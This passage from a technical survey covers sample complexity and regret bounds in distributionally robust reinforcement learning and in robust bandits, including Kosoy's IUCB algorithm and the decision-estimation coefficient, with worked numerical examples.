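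At the other extreme, when the radius $\sigma$ is large, the KL problem becomes simple. A distribution that puts all its probability on one next state has a divergence of $\ln(1/q)$ from the centre, where $q$ is that state's probability under the centre. When $\sigma\ge\ln(1/p_{\min})$, nature can therefore choose any possible next state with certainty. For $p_{\min}=0.01$, this requires a radius of at least about 4.6. The agent then needs to know only which next states are possible, and about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples are enough to see them all. This number doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, because the exact probabilities no longer matter.

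### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent with a fixed dataset cannot ask for more samples where it needs them. Suppose every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction $\mu_{\min}$ of the data. Shi and colleagues show that their simulator bounds then hold with $1/\mu_{\min}$ in place of $SA$, so the total-variation bound becomes

$$\frac{H_\gamma^2\min\{H_\gamma,1/\sigma\}}{\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

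and the chi-squared bound becomes $H_\gamma^4(1+\sigma)/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$. As the radius goes to zero, the total-variation bound approaches $H_\gamma^3/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$, the corresponding figure for an ordinary MDP. If the data are spread evenly over 1,000 pairs, $1/\mu_{\min}$ is 1,000 and the agent loses nothing compared with a simulator. If the rarest pair makes up one sample in 100,000, the bound is 100 times larger.

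Few real datasets contain every pair. A hospital's records, for instance, will not include treatments that no doctor would give. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) gives guarantees for datasets with partial coverage, in both episodic and discounted problems. For episodes of $H$ steps and a total-variation ball, Lu and colleagues cite a bound by Blanchet and co-authors of order

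$$\frac{C\,H^4S^2A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover what a robust policy needs. An ordinary agent can manage with data on the states that a good policy reaches under the centre. A robust agent also needs data on the states that the policy would reach if nature chose the worst law in the ball, and following a good policy in the training environment may never produce those data.

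### A state that training never visits

The same difficulty is more serious when the agent has to collect its own data. In the online setting it starts each episode in a given state of the training environment and can reach other states only by acting. After $K$ episodes with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, its robust regret is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^*(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big],$$

where both values are worst cases over the ball and $s_1$ is the starting state. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses the same definition. This is the total suboptimality of the policies, not their maximin regret.

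Lu and colleagues prove that this regret can grow linearly in $K$ for every algorithm. Their example has two states, two actions and three steps per episode. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. The agent starts in the good state, and under the centre of the uncertainty set it always stays there. If it were in the bad state at the second step, one action would lead back to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a smaller probability $q$. The two possible models differ only in which action is better. The uncertainty set is a total-variation ball of radius $\sigma\le q$.

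Take $p=0.8$, $q=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, and work backwards. At the last step, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0. At the second step, nature moves the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1, so the good state is worth $1+0.9=1.9$. In the bad state, nature lowers the chance of return by 0.1, so this state is worth 0.7 with the better action and 0.1 with the worse one. At the first step the robust value is therefore

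$$1+0.9\cdot1.9+0.1\cdot0.7=2.78$$

with the better action and

$$1+0.9\cdot1.9+0.1\cdot0.1=2.72$$

with the worse one.

The difference is 0.06, or $\sigma(p-q)$ in general. The agent cannot learn which action is better, because in training it never leaves the good state. It earns 3 in every episode and observes the same things in both models. Whatever it plans to do in the bad state, its losses in the two models add up to 0.06 per episode, so in at least one of them it loses 0.03 or more on average. Over a million episodes, its regret in that model is at least 30,000. Lu and colleagues build on this example to obtain a lower bound of order $\sigma HK$ for longer episodes.

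With a simulator, twenty queries of each action in the bad state would be enough to identify the better one with probability above 0.999. Lu and colleagues call the obstacle "support shift" because the worst-case law in the uncertainty set gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under the law at the set's centre.

It doesn't help much if every state can be reached under the centre, because the probability of reaching some of them can be tiny. If the agent slips from the good state to the bad one with probability $2^{-H}$ at each step, that probability is about one in a billion when episodes have 30 steps. Dong and co-authors claimed in 2022 that regret of order $\sqrt K$ is possible whenever the centre gives every next state a positive probability, but Lu and colleagues report that the proof misuses a lemma and that the bound is invalid.

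### When the worst state is worth nothing

The example depends on the agent being able to earn reward in the bad state, since otherwise it wouldn't need to know what to do there. Based on this observation, Lu and colleagues assume that there is some state from which even the best policy has a worst-case total reward of zero. They call this assumption "vanishing minimal value". Since rewards are never negative, it implies that every policy has a worst-case value of zero in some state at every step.

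The worst case in a total-variation ball now moves probability $\sigma$ from the best next states to a worthless one. For example, let the centre lead to a state worth 20 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 10 with probability 0.3, and let a third state be worth 0. With $\sigma=0.1$, the worst case is $0.6\cdot20+0.3\cdot10=15$. The agent can compute the same value without data on the third state. It takes the worst case over distributions that give no state more than $1/0.9$ times its probability under the centre, then multiplies the result by 0.9. The worst such distribution gives the state worth 20 a probability of two thirds and the state worth 10 a probability of one third. Its expected value is 16.67, and 0.9 times this is again 15. The distributions in this smaller set include only states that the centre can reach, and none of them makes a state much more likely than it was in training.

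A sufficient condition is that the environment has "fail-states", which give no reward and which the agent can never leave, such as a broken robot or the end of a game. Adding an unreachable fail-state to an ordinary MDP changes nothing, but in a robust MDP with a total-variation ball, nature can then send the agent there from any state. In the two-state example, this would replace a possible recovery from the bad state with permanent failure. The assumption is therefore reasonable if the real environment contains such failures, but a designer who adds a fail-state only to make the theorem apply will get a policy for a different problem.

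Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates the centre from counts of past transitions, computes robust values with a bonus for pairs it has rarely tried, and follows the policy that looks best. It is optimistic about the centre and pessimistic within the ball. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, its regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,H^2SAK},$$

ignoring logarithms and terms that grow more slowly with $K$. The number of episodes it needs to find a policy within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best is of order

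$$\frac{\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $\sigma=0$ these bounds become $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ and $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible orders for an ordinary episodic MDP. With 100 steps and a radius of 0.1, the robust agent needs about a tenth as many episodes as an agent in an ordinary MDP. A simulator gives the same reduction, so under the assumption, having to explore requires almost no extra data.

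The 2026 revision of the paper applies the result to stock control when demand may differ from the demand seen in training. The model includes an emergency state that the shop cannot leave. If the shop can store $I$ items, hold unfilled orders for up to $B$ items and order up to $Q$ at a time, the number of episodes is of order $\min\{H,1/\sigma\}H^2(B+I)Q/\varepsilon^2$. Lu and colleagues also show that no such state is needed if the designer replaces the total-variation ball with a limit on how many times more likely nature can make any next state. This result requires discounted rewards, with a discount factor no larger than the reciprocal of that limit.

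### Other online results

A KL ball avoids the extreme form of support shift, because nature cannot reach a state that is impossible under the centre. It can still make a very rare state common. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) studies a variant in which nature may choose any law but pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence. The regret is of order

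$$\big(1+\beta e^{H/\beta}\sqrt S\big)\Big(C_{vr}SAH+H\sqrt{C_{vr}SAK}\Big),$$

ignoring logarithms, where $C_{vr}$ is a further constant in the analysis. This grows as $\sqrt K$, like the regret in an ordinary MDP, but the exponential factor can be enormous. It is about 2.7 if $\beta=H$ and about 22,000 if $\beta=H/10$, which is when nature can deviate more cheaply.

When a problem has too many states to list in a table, the learner has to generalise from one state to another. In *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, Gu, He and colleagues (2025) describe states and actions by features, as in a linear bandit. They improve the policy directly while penalising it for moving away from a reference policy, and prove that regret grows more slowly than $K$.

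Regret can also arise without support shift. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) points out that a robust problem with one step per episode is an ordinary bandit, since there is no next state for nature to choose. The bandit lower bound, of order $\sqrt{MK}$ for $M$ arms and $K$ episodes, therefore applies even if the worst-case transition law reaches no new states.

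Lu and colleagues' revision also adds an opponent who may change strategy between episodes and whose actions the learner can see. Regret is measured against the reward the learner could guarantee under the worst combination of opponent and transition law. If the learner has $A$ actions and the opponent has $B$, the regret is of order $\min\{H,1/\sigma\}HS\sqrt{ABK}$, under a similar assumption about a worthless state. When $B=1$, the problem reduces to the single-agent one, but this bound is larger than the single-agent bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S\min\{H,1/\sigma\}}$.

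### Who chooses the centre and the radius?

All these bounds assume that the centre is realizable, so the training environment must be an MDP with one fixed law. The real environment may follow a different law, but the guarantee holds only if that law is inside the ball.

Shi and colleagues remark that designers often pick the ball by hand. Samples from the centre don't help with this choice, because they contain no information about how the real environment will differ from the training one. In the shopkeeper's problem, the radius was 0.1 if she ordered and 0.3 if she waited, and she chose to order. With a radius of 0.1 for both, waiting would be worth 15.6 and ordering 15.4, so she would wait. She could not determine which of these decisions is right even if she knew both centres exactly.

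## How much regret does it cost to learn an unknown set of outcome distributions for each action?

The shopkeeper could not learn the right radius because all her data came from the centre of the uncertainty set. An agent that acts in the real environment from the start sees outcomes that nature has chosen, so it may be able to learn the sets. The simplest problem of this kind is the robust bandit, which Kosoy introduced in 2024 as the "imprecise bandit". Each arm has an unknown credal set of outcome distributions. In every round, the agent chooses an arm, nature chooses a distribution from that arm's set, and the agent observes an outcome drawn from it. Kosoy measures the agent's maximin regret.

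### A city with three roads

In Kosoy's traffic-light example, one road runs from a residential district to the beach, another from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. An arm sets how long the lights stay red and green at the two crossings. Each day's outcome is the number of trips on each road, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reward is minus the total time drivers spend at red lights. If a light is red for $u$ seconds in a cycle of $L$ seconds, a driver meets a red light with probability $u/L$ and then waits $u/2$ seconds on average, so the expected wait is $u^2/(2L)$.

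The city doesn't know the average number of leisure trips from the district, $z_1$, or the average number of trips on the crossing road, $z_2$. Each hypothesis fixes both numbers and leaves nature to divide the leisure trips between the beach and the cinema.

Suppose that every cycle lasts 60 seconds, $z_1=0.8$ and $z_2=0.2$. If both lights are red for leisure drivers for 20 seconds, those drivers wait 3.3 seconds on average wherever they go. Drivers on the crossing road wait 13.3 seconds at each of two lights. The expected total is

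$$0.8\cdot3.33+0.2\cdot2\cdot13.33=8.$$

No other setting has a better worst case. With 30 seconds of red on the way to the beach and 10 on the way to the cinema, all the leisure drivers might go to the beach, and the total would be about 11.7.

The city can learn $z_1$ and $z_2$ by counting trips, and it learns equally fast however it sets the lights, because neither number depends on them. In the three-symptom example, the doctor's problem is harder because the chances of the symptoms depend on the doses. She has to choose doses that are informative as well as good for the patient.

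### Why the reward is usually too little feedback

The agent in a robust bandit usually needs to see more than its reward, which is all the agent in an ordinary bandit needs. For example, the city can estimate both $z_1$ and $z_2$ from any one setting of the lights if it counts trips. If it knew only the total waiting time, it could not separate them from a single setting.

Another, more general obstacle arises when the reward is the only feedback and a hypothesis puts a linear constraint on its mean. If the constraint is an equation, it fixes the mean, and the problem is an ordinary bandit. To leave nature any choice, the constraint has to be an inequality, such as "the mean reward of arm $x$ is at least $z\cdot x$". Here $x$ is the arm's list of features, $z$ is a list of unknown weights, and $z\cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the features.

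Inequalities are hard to learn from. Say the agent pulls arm $x$ many times and the average reward is 0.7. If the hypotheses were equations, this would rule out every $z$ for which $z\cdot x$ is not close to 0.7, but with inequalities it rules out only those for which $z\cdot x$ is clearly above 0.7. An optimistic agent chose $x$ because $z\cdot x$ was high for some hypothesis $z$. It now discards that hypothesis and its near neighbours, but most of the class remains. Kosoy reports that simple examples of this type often have poor regret bounds.

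Richer outcomes allow equations that still leave nature a choice. The city's equation requires beach trips and cinema trips to add up to $z_1$ on average, which nature can satisfy in many ways. The agent can sometimes obtain a richer outcome from the reward alone by recording the square of each reward alongside the reward itself. A hypothesis can then fix the average square and leave the mean reward free within a range.

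### Linear constraints with unknown coefficients

Kosoy's theorem covers credal sets that equations of this kind define. For arm $x$ and hypothesis $z$, the mean outcome $\bar y$ must satisfy

$$F(x,z,\bar y)=0,$$

where $F$ is a list of $m$ linear functions of $\bar y$. Their coefficients depend linearly on $z$ but can depend on the arm in any continuous way. In the city, $m=2$ and the equations are $\bar y_{\text{beach}}+\bar y_{\text{cinema}}-z_1=0$ and $\bar y_{\text{crossing}}-z_2=0$. The credal set contains every distribution whose mean solves the equations.

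The solutions form a flat, which may be a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Nature can choose any mean in the part of the flat that lies inside the space of possible outcomes. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome, and a small change in the outcome must change the reward only a little. The reward need not vary smoothly with the arm.

If the outcomes are symptoms or other events without a numerical scale, the "mean outcome" is the list of their probabilities, and the equations constrain these probabilities directly. A linear equation can also fix a conditional probability. For example, "half of the patients with a fever also have a cough" means that the probability of having both equals half the probability of having a fever.

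### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), works in cycles. Like the learner for the two-arm example, it is optimistic across hypotheses and pessimistic within each one.

At the start, the confidence set $Q$ contains every hypothesis. In each cycle, IUCB finds the hypothesis in $Q$ with the highest maximin value and pulls that hypothesis's maximin arm repeatedly. After $\tau$ pulls it has an average outcome $\bar y$. Some parameter vectors $z$ solve $F(x,z,\bar y)=0$ exactly, and for every hypothesis $z'$ in $Q$ the algorithm computes the distance $\rho(z')$ to the nearest of them. A large distance means that $z'$ fits the data badly. The agent keeps pulling the same arm until

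$$\sqrt{\tau}\,\max_{z'\in Q}\rho(z')\ \ge\ 2(D+1)\,\eta,$$

where $D$ is the dimension of the parameter space and $\eta$ sets the margin for noise. It then removes from $Q$ all hypotheses with $\rho(z')>\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$ and begins the next cycle.

The city's first optimistic hypothesis is that there is no traffic. Suppose that after some days the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, with a margin of 0.1 on each. The city now considers $z_1$ from 0.7 to 0.9 and $z_2$ from 0.1 to 0.3, and optimistically picks 0.7 and 0.1. The best setting for those values is 13.3 seconds of red for leisure drivers. Under the true values, this setting has a worst-case total wait of 8.44, compared with 8 for the correct setting. The difference shrinks as the margins shrink.

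The agent repeats one arm because the equations differ between arms. Nature may choose a different distribution on every pull, but the mean of each distribution lies on the same flat, so the average of these means does too. The observed average therefore differs from a point on the flat only by noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. With a suitable $\eta$, the true hypothesis is very likely to stay in $Q$ throughout.

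The stopping rule waits until the data can remove a large part of $Q$. When a cycle ends, the worst-fitting hypothesis is at least $2(D+1)$ times as far away as the margin allows, so the update makes $Q$ much narrower in one direction. Kosoy proves that such a cut removes at least a fraction $1/e^2$, or about 13.5 per cent, of the volume of the convex hull of $Q$. Once the hull is very thin in some direction, the same argument applies to the remaining directions. Over $T$ rounds, at most about

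$$6.9\,D^2\ln\big(DR\sqrt T\big)$$

cycles can take place while $Q$ is still wide enough to matter, where $R$ is a property of the class explained below. For $D=2$, $R=2$ and a million rounds, that is about 230 cycles.

A cycle may also never end. If nature keeps producing outcomes that fit every hypothesis in $Q$, the agent will pull the same arm forever and never find out which hypothesis is true. It loses nothing by this, because outcomes that fit the optimistic hypothesis give at least that hypothesis's maximin value on average, which is at least as high as the true hypothesis's maximin value.

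### The root-T bound

The agent loses reward only if the average outcome in a cycle differs from what the optimistic hypothesis allows. Before the cycle ends, the stopping rule keeps that difference below a constant times $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, so a cycle of $\tau$ rounds costs at most order $\sqrt{\tau}$. If there are $n$ cycles in $T$ rounds, the sum of these square roots is at most $\sqrt{nT}$. Since $n$ is of order $D^2$, the total regret is of order

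$$\frac{R\,D^2\,m^{5/6}}{\text{sine}}\,\sqrt{T},$$

ignoring logarithms and a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$. The number of arms and their dimension don't appear in this bound. IUCB only ever pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis, so the number of unknown parameters also limits how many kinds of arm it has to consider. The journal version of Kosoy's work, published in 2025, adds a bound of the same order that holds with high probability and not just on average.

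The rate $\sqrt T$ is the best possible, since the class of problems includes ordinary linear bandits. Kosoy doesn't know whether the regret has to depend on the number of equations $m$. A later algorithm by Appel and Kosoy replaces the factor $D^2$ with $D$.

With realistic numbers, the bound can be too large to be useful. For the doctor, Kosoy calculates that the sine parameter is 1, $R$ is at most 12, $D$ is 10 and $m$ is 5. The bound is then about $4{,}600\sqrt T$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed $T$, and $4{,}600\sqrt T$ is larger than $T$ for the first 21 million rounds or so. At one prescription a month, that is more than 1.7 million years. IUCB may do far better than its bound, but for this patient the theorem guarantees only that the doctor will eventually learn.

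### What the sine parameter measures

The agent learns equations whose solutions form a flat that extends beyond the space of possible outcomes, but nature can choose only from the part of the flat inside that space. The sine parameter measures how wrong the agent can be about that part when it knows the flat only approximately.

Let the possible mean outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and let the flat be a line. If the line passes through the centre, a point of the disc that is 0.01 away from the line is also about 0.01 away from the part of the line inside the disc. If the line only touches the edge, the point of contact is the only part of the line in the disc, and another point on the edge can be 0.01 away from the line but 0.14 away from the point of contact. An error of 0.01 in the equation can therefore become an error of 0.14 in the outcome, and the reward can be wrong by a similar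 amount.

For a flat $B$ and an outcome space $\mathcal D$, the exact definition is

$$\text{sine}(B,\mathcal D)=\inf_{p\in B\setminus\mathcal D}\frac{\text{dist}(p,\mathcal D)}{\text{dist}(p,B\cap\mathcal D)}.$$

The infimum is over the points of the flat that lie outside the outcome space. The sine parameter of a class is the smallest such value over all arms and hypotheses. For a line at distance $h$ from the centre of the disc, it equals $\sqrt{1-h^2}$, the sine of the angle at which the line crosses the edge. It falls from 1 at the centre to 0.8 at $h=0.6$, about 0.14 at $h=0.99$ and 0 when the line is tangent. The parameter enters the bound because the proof uses the fact that the distance from an outcome to the allowed part of the flat is at most $1+1/\text{sine}$ times its distance to the whole flat.

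Many natural models have a large sine parameter. When there are finitely many outcomes, an equation that fixes one conditional probability has a sine of exactly 1. If a model fixes the probabilities of $k$ events, and any combination of them can occur, the sine is at least $1/k$. If a model builds the outcome in stages, with separate equations for each stage given the earlier ones, its sine is at least the smallest sine of any stage. The doctor's model has this form, with one symptom per stage, which is why its sine is 1.

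### What R measures

For a class with a single equation, the equation sets a linear function of the mean outcome to zero. The size of this function is its largest absolute value on the outcome space, and $R$ is the ratio of the largest size to the smallest over all arms and hypotheses. Multiplying the equation by a nonzero constant doesn't change its solutions, so we can first choose a separate constant for each arm and each hypothesis to make $R$ as small as possible. With several equations, the definition is similar but uses matrix norms.

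$R$ is large when the equation nearly vanishes for some combinations of arm and hypothesis. A tiny shift in $z$ can then completely change the predictions for an arm, even though the coefficients depend linearly on $z$. When each hypothesis predicts a single mean outcome that is linear in the parameters, $R$ is at most 2.

In her commentary *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy describes $R$ as a "generalized condition number" and the sine parameter as a "generalized sine", and says that neither has a counterpart in classical bandit theory. A condition number measures how much solving a system of equations can magnify errors in the data.

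### When regret grows only logarithmically

In an ordinary bandit, regret grows logarithmically if the best arm beats every other arm by a fixed gap. Kosoy proves a logarithmic bound for robust bandits with a positive gap, but this gap can't simply be the difference between the worst-case values of the best and next-best arms.

Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.5, and arm B's mean can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, but the agent doesn't know the lower limit. The arms' worst-case means differ by 0.2, but nature may give B a mean just below 0.5, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt T$. The rewards then look almost the same as those from a model in which B's lower limit is just above 0.5, where abandoning B would be a mistake. To keep regret of order $\sqrt T$ under every hypothesis, the agent must therefore keep trying B for a number of rounds proportional to $T$, which adds regret of order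 $\sqrt T$. This can't happen in an ordinary bandit, because an arm with a mean of 0.3 keeps that mean.

One condition that excludes such behaviour is that the best arm's worst case exceeds the *best* case of every other arm by at least $g$. Every pull of a wrong arm then costs at least $g$. A cycle of $\tau$ rounds costs at most $b\sqrt\tau$ for some constant $b$, so a cycle on a wrong arm has $g\tau\le b\sqrt\tau$. It can last at most $b^2/g^2$ rounds and cost at most $b^2/g$. Adding up the cycles gives a regret of order

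$$\frac{R^2D^4m^{5/3}}{\text{sine}^2\,g},$$

multiplied by powers of $\ln T$. If each credal set contains one distribution, best and worst cases are equal and $g$ is the classical gap.

The ranges of the arms may overlap if there is a gap between hypotheses instead. In the two-arm example with means of 0.6 for A and 0.4 to 0.9 for B, the optimistic model guaranteed a mean of at least 0.8 from B. If that model is wrong, the true maximin value is 0.6, so nature can lower B's mean to as much as 0.2 below the guarantee without causing any regret. The agent therefore either receives enough reward to avoid regret or soon finds evidence against the model. When the guarantee exceeds the true value by $g$, the regret from a cycle is at most $b\sqrt\tau-g\tau$, which is never more than $b^2/4g$.

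Both conditions are hard to meet. The first fails whenever a poor arm might occasionally do well. The second usually fails when the unknown parameters can vary continuously, because some false hypotheses then predict only slightly more reward than the true one does.

### Why the sine parameter cannot be dropped

Kosoy proves that a regret bound of the form "a polynomial in the dimensions times $T^c$", with a fixed $c < 1$, cannot hold for all these problems unless it also depends on both the sine parameter and $R$. For the sine parameter, the proof uses a limit in which equations become inequalities, so the allowed means fill a half-space instead of a flat.

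Such a limit is easy to construct. Let the outcome consist of a reward between −1 and 1 and an alarm that either sounds or stays silent. For arm $x$ and unknown weights $z$, both of them points on the unit sphere in $D$ dimensions, the hypothesis says

$$\text{mean reward}=z\cdot x+c\cdot\text{chance of alarm}.$$

Nature can raise the mean reward above $z\cdot x$ only by also making the chance of an alarm greater than zero. If $c$ is far larger than the number of rounds, the alarm will almost certainly never sound, and the agent sees the same rewards as if the rule were "at least $z\cdot x$". The line defined by the equation is then almost parallel to the edge of the outcome space where the chance of an alarm is zero, and the sine of the angle between them is of order $1/c$.

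The best worst case is 1, at the arm $x=z$. Suppose nature pays exactly $1-\delta$ on every arm where the rule permits it, which means wherever $z\cdot x\le 1-\delta$. The agent loses $\delta$ per round and learns nothing about $z$ until it tries an arm inside a small cap around $z$. The cap covers a fraction of the sphere of order $\delta^{(D-1)/2}$. With $T$ attempts the agent cannot search the whole sphere if $\delta$ is a small multiple of $T^{-2/(D-1)}$. Under some hypotheses it will probably miss the cap throughout, and it then loses $\delta T$, which is of order

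$$T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}.$$

This is also the exponent in Kosoy's lower bound for the half-space limit. It is 0.75 for $D=9$ and 0.9 for $D=21$. With $D=21$ and a million rounds, counting how many separate caps fit on the sphere shows that the regret is at least about 17,000 under some hypothesis, compared with $\sqrt T=1{,}000$. An ordinary linear bandit with 21 weights has regret of order $\sqrt T$, so having few parameters is not enough to make a class easy to learn. For $D$ below 5, the exponent is less than one half, and the usual regret from noisy rewards is larger.

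When nature uses this strategy, the regret in the half-space limit still grows more slowly than $T$ for any fixed $D$. But the exponent of $T$ approaches 1 as $D$ increases, so a bound without the sine parameter would need an exponent that depends on the dimension.

### Why R cannot be dropped

A class can be hard to learn because of $R$ even if nature has no choice at all. Let arms $x$ and hypotheses $z$ be directions in the plane, written as points on a circle of radius 1. The reward is 1 or 0, and the probability $p$ of a 1 satisfies

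$$(1-z\cdot x)\,p=\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

for a tiny known number $\varepsilon$. This is one linear equation in $p$, and its coefficients depend on $z$ in the required way. Each arm has a single definite probability, so the sine parameter is 1. If the agent picks the right direction, $z\cdot x=1$ and the reward is always 1. For any direction that is noticeably different, the first coefficient is far larger than $\varepsilon$ and the reward is almost always 0.

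The size of the equation ranges from $\varepsilon$ to 2, so $R=2/\varepsilon$, and no rescaling makes it smaller. With 4,000 equally spaced directions and $\varepsilon=3\times10^{-12}$, each arm is close enough to at most one direction to have a real chance of a reward. In 1,000 rounds the agent can test at most a quarter of the directions, and the total chance of a lucky reward from arms that aren't close to the true direction is below 1 per cent. So for at least one true direction, the agent's expected regret is at least about 740 out of a possible 1,000. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, the same happens for any number of rounds, so without a limit on $R$ the worst-case regret is proportional to $T$, even in two dimensions.

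When $\varepsilon$ isn't so small, wrong directions yield rewards often enough for the learner to tell which way to turn. The IUCB regret bound for this class is of order $\sqrt T/\varepsilon$.

### Linear bandits and games with unknown payoffs

In the ordinary linear bandit, the outcome is the reward and the equation is $\bar y=z\cdot x$. The sine parameter is 1, $R$ is at most 2 and $m=1$, so IUCB has regret of order $D^2\sqrt T$. This is a factor of $D$ worse than the regret of the algorithm by Dani, Hayes and Kakade, which is the better choice for a designer who knows that the mean rewards are fixed.

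Another special case is a repeated zero-sum game whose payoffs the agent doesn't know. In a matrix game, one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the row player's average payoff. In 1968, Alfredo Baños showed that a player who starts without knowing the payoffs can obtain at least the value of the game on average in the long run. Brendan O'Donoghue, Tor Lattimore and Ian Osband later studied how much regret the player incurs while learning, and Kosoy points out that their problem and their notion of regret both fit the robust bandit.

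A zero-sum matrix game with unknown average payoffs fits this model if each random strategy over the rows is treated as one arm. The outcome consists of the row, the column and the payoff. Each row must have the probability that the arm assigns to it, the opponent's column must be independent of the row, and the average payoff in each cell must equal an unknown number. For a fixed arm, these conditions are all linear equations. The opponent's choice of columns remains free, and the maximin value of the model is the value of the game.

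Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Row 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An agent that knows these numbers plays row 1 a third of the time and guarantees 0.47 per round. Suppose instead that the agent doesn't know them and the opponent always plays column 1. The agent gets no data on column 2, so an optimistic agent assumes that column 2's payoffs are high and ends up playing row 1 every time, earning 0.8. If the opponent then switches to column 2, the agent earns only 0.2 for a while, but it begins to learn the missing payoffs.

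When there are few rows, Exp3 is a simpler solution. It treats each row as an arm and has low maximin regret without estimating the payoffs. For a game with 10 rows and 10 columns, its bound has a factor of $\sqrt{10\ln 10}$, which is about 5, whereas the factor $D^2$ in the IUCB bound is at least 10,000 because there are 100 unknown payoffs. As Kosoy notes, the bounds that O'Donoghue and his co-authors prove are no better than the bound for Exp3, although Exp3 did worse in their experiments. IUCB's guarantee is therefore most valuable when a few parameters describe infinitely many arms, as in the city and doctor problems. IUCB does not come with an efficient way to find the optimistic hypothesis, but Kosoy and Pathak have since given a polynomial-time learner for a special case.

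### Bandits with multiple priors

Economists and mathematicians also study bandits in which the agent holds many priors, but they usually look for the best policy for an agent with given beliefs. John Gittins proved the classical result for a single prior. If the arms are independent and the agent discounts future rewards, the best policy is to compute a number for each arm from that arm's history alone and always pull the arm with the highest number. This number, called the Gittins index, includes the value of what the agent might learn from the arm.

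Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Gittins’ theorem under uncertainty*, extend the theorem to nonlinear expectations, which include lower expectations. They show that a Gittins-type index still gives optimal choices if the arms are independent and the definition of optimality is somewhat relaxed. The extension is difficult because the agent's actions determine what it will observe, and those observations affect how it evaluates later uncertainty. They also use a numerical example to study how willingness to explore interacts with aversion to uncertainty.

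An optimal policy in this sense can have large maximin regret, because it may never try a good arm that looks bad under the agent's beliefs. The policy is right for that agent's beliefs and discount factor, whereas a regret bound requires one algorithm to do nearly as well as an informed agent under every hypothesis in the class, including those that a pessimist would not think worth testing.

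## Which classes of set-valued models can be learned at all?

A very small sine parameter or a very large $R$ can make a robust bandit very hard to learn, but these numbers are defined only for classes given by linear equations. Other classes need a more general test. A class is power-law learnable if some algorithm has maximin regret of order at most $T^c$, for a fixed $c<1$, under every model in the class. The algorithm may depend on the number of rounds $T$. For ordinary models, which give each action a single distribution, the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) nearly determines whether a class is learnable in this sense. Appel and Kosoy adapted the DEC to credal sets.

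### What the DEC measures

An agent can keep losing reward only while its observations fail to distinguish the true model from its current estimate. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) quantified this idea in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*. Their framework assumes realizability and covers any problem in which each action has one fixed but unknown distribution of outcomes. An action can be a bandit arm or a policy for a whole episode.

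They measure how easily outcomes distinguish two distributions by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$\text{Hel}^2(\mu,\nu)=\tfrac12\sum_o\big(\sqrt{\mu(o)}-\sqrt{\nu(o)}\big)^2=1-\sum_o\sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)},$$

although they leave out the factor of one half, which changes only constants. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The number of observations needed to tell two distributions apart is of order $1/\text{Hel}^2$. For two coins that land heads with chances 0.5 and 0.6, the squared distance is about 0.005, so an agent needs a few hundred tosses.

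The version that is easiest to interpret is the constrained DEC, from Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of models, $\hat M$ the agent's current estimate and $p$ the distribution from which it draws its next action. Then

$$\text{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\hat M)=\min_p\max_{M\in\mathcal H}\Big\{\max_a f^M(a)-E_{a\sim p}[f^M(a)]\ :\ E_{a\sim p}\big[\text{Hel}^2(\hat M(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

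where $f^M(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ under $M$. The condition after the colon keeps only the models that the agent could hardly distinguish from its estimate by acting according to $p$. The agent looks for a $p$ that loses little under all of them.

Suppose that under the estimated model, each of $A$ arms gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. In the model for arm $i$, that arm instead gives a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$. Whatever $p$ the agent chooses, some arm has a probability of at most $1/A$. If that arm is the good one, the agent loses at least $(1-1/A)\Delta$ per round, but the expected squared distance is only about $\Delta^2/(2A)$. The model therefore stays within the limit if $\Delta=\varepsilon\sqrt{2A}$, and the DEC is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt A$.

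Over $T$ rounds the agent can detect an average squared distance of about $1/T$, which suggests setting $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt T$. Multiplying the DEC by $T$ then gives $\sqrt{AT}$, the familiar rate for bandits. Foster and colleagues prove that this works in general. Ignoring logarithms, every algorithm has a regret of at least

$$T\cdot\text{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)\quad\text{with}\quad\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{1/T}$$

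under some model, and one algorithm achieves the same expression with $\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal H|/T}$. Here $\text{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ is the DEC for the worst estimate. This estimate may be a mixture of models that does not itself belong to the class, and the lower bound shows that the theory has to allow for such mixtures.

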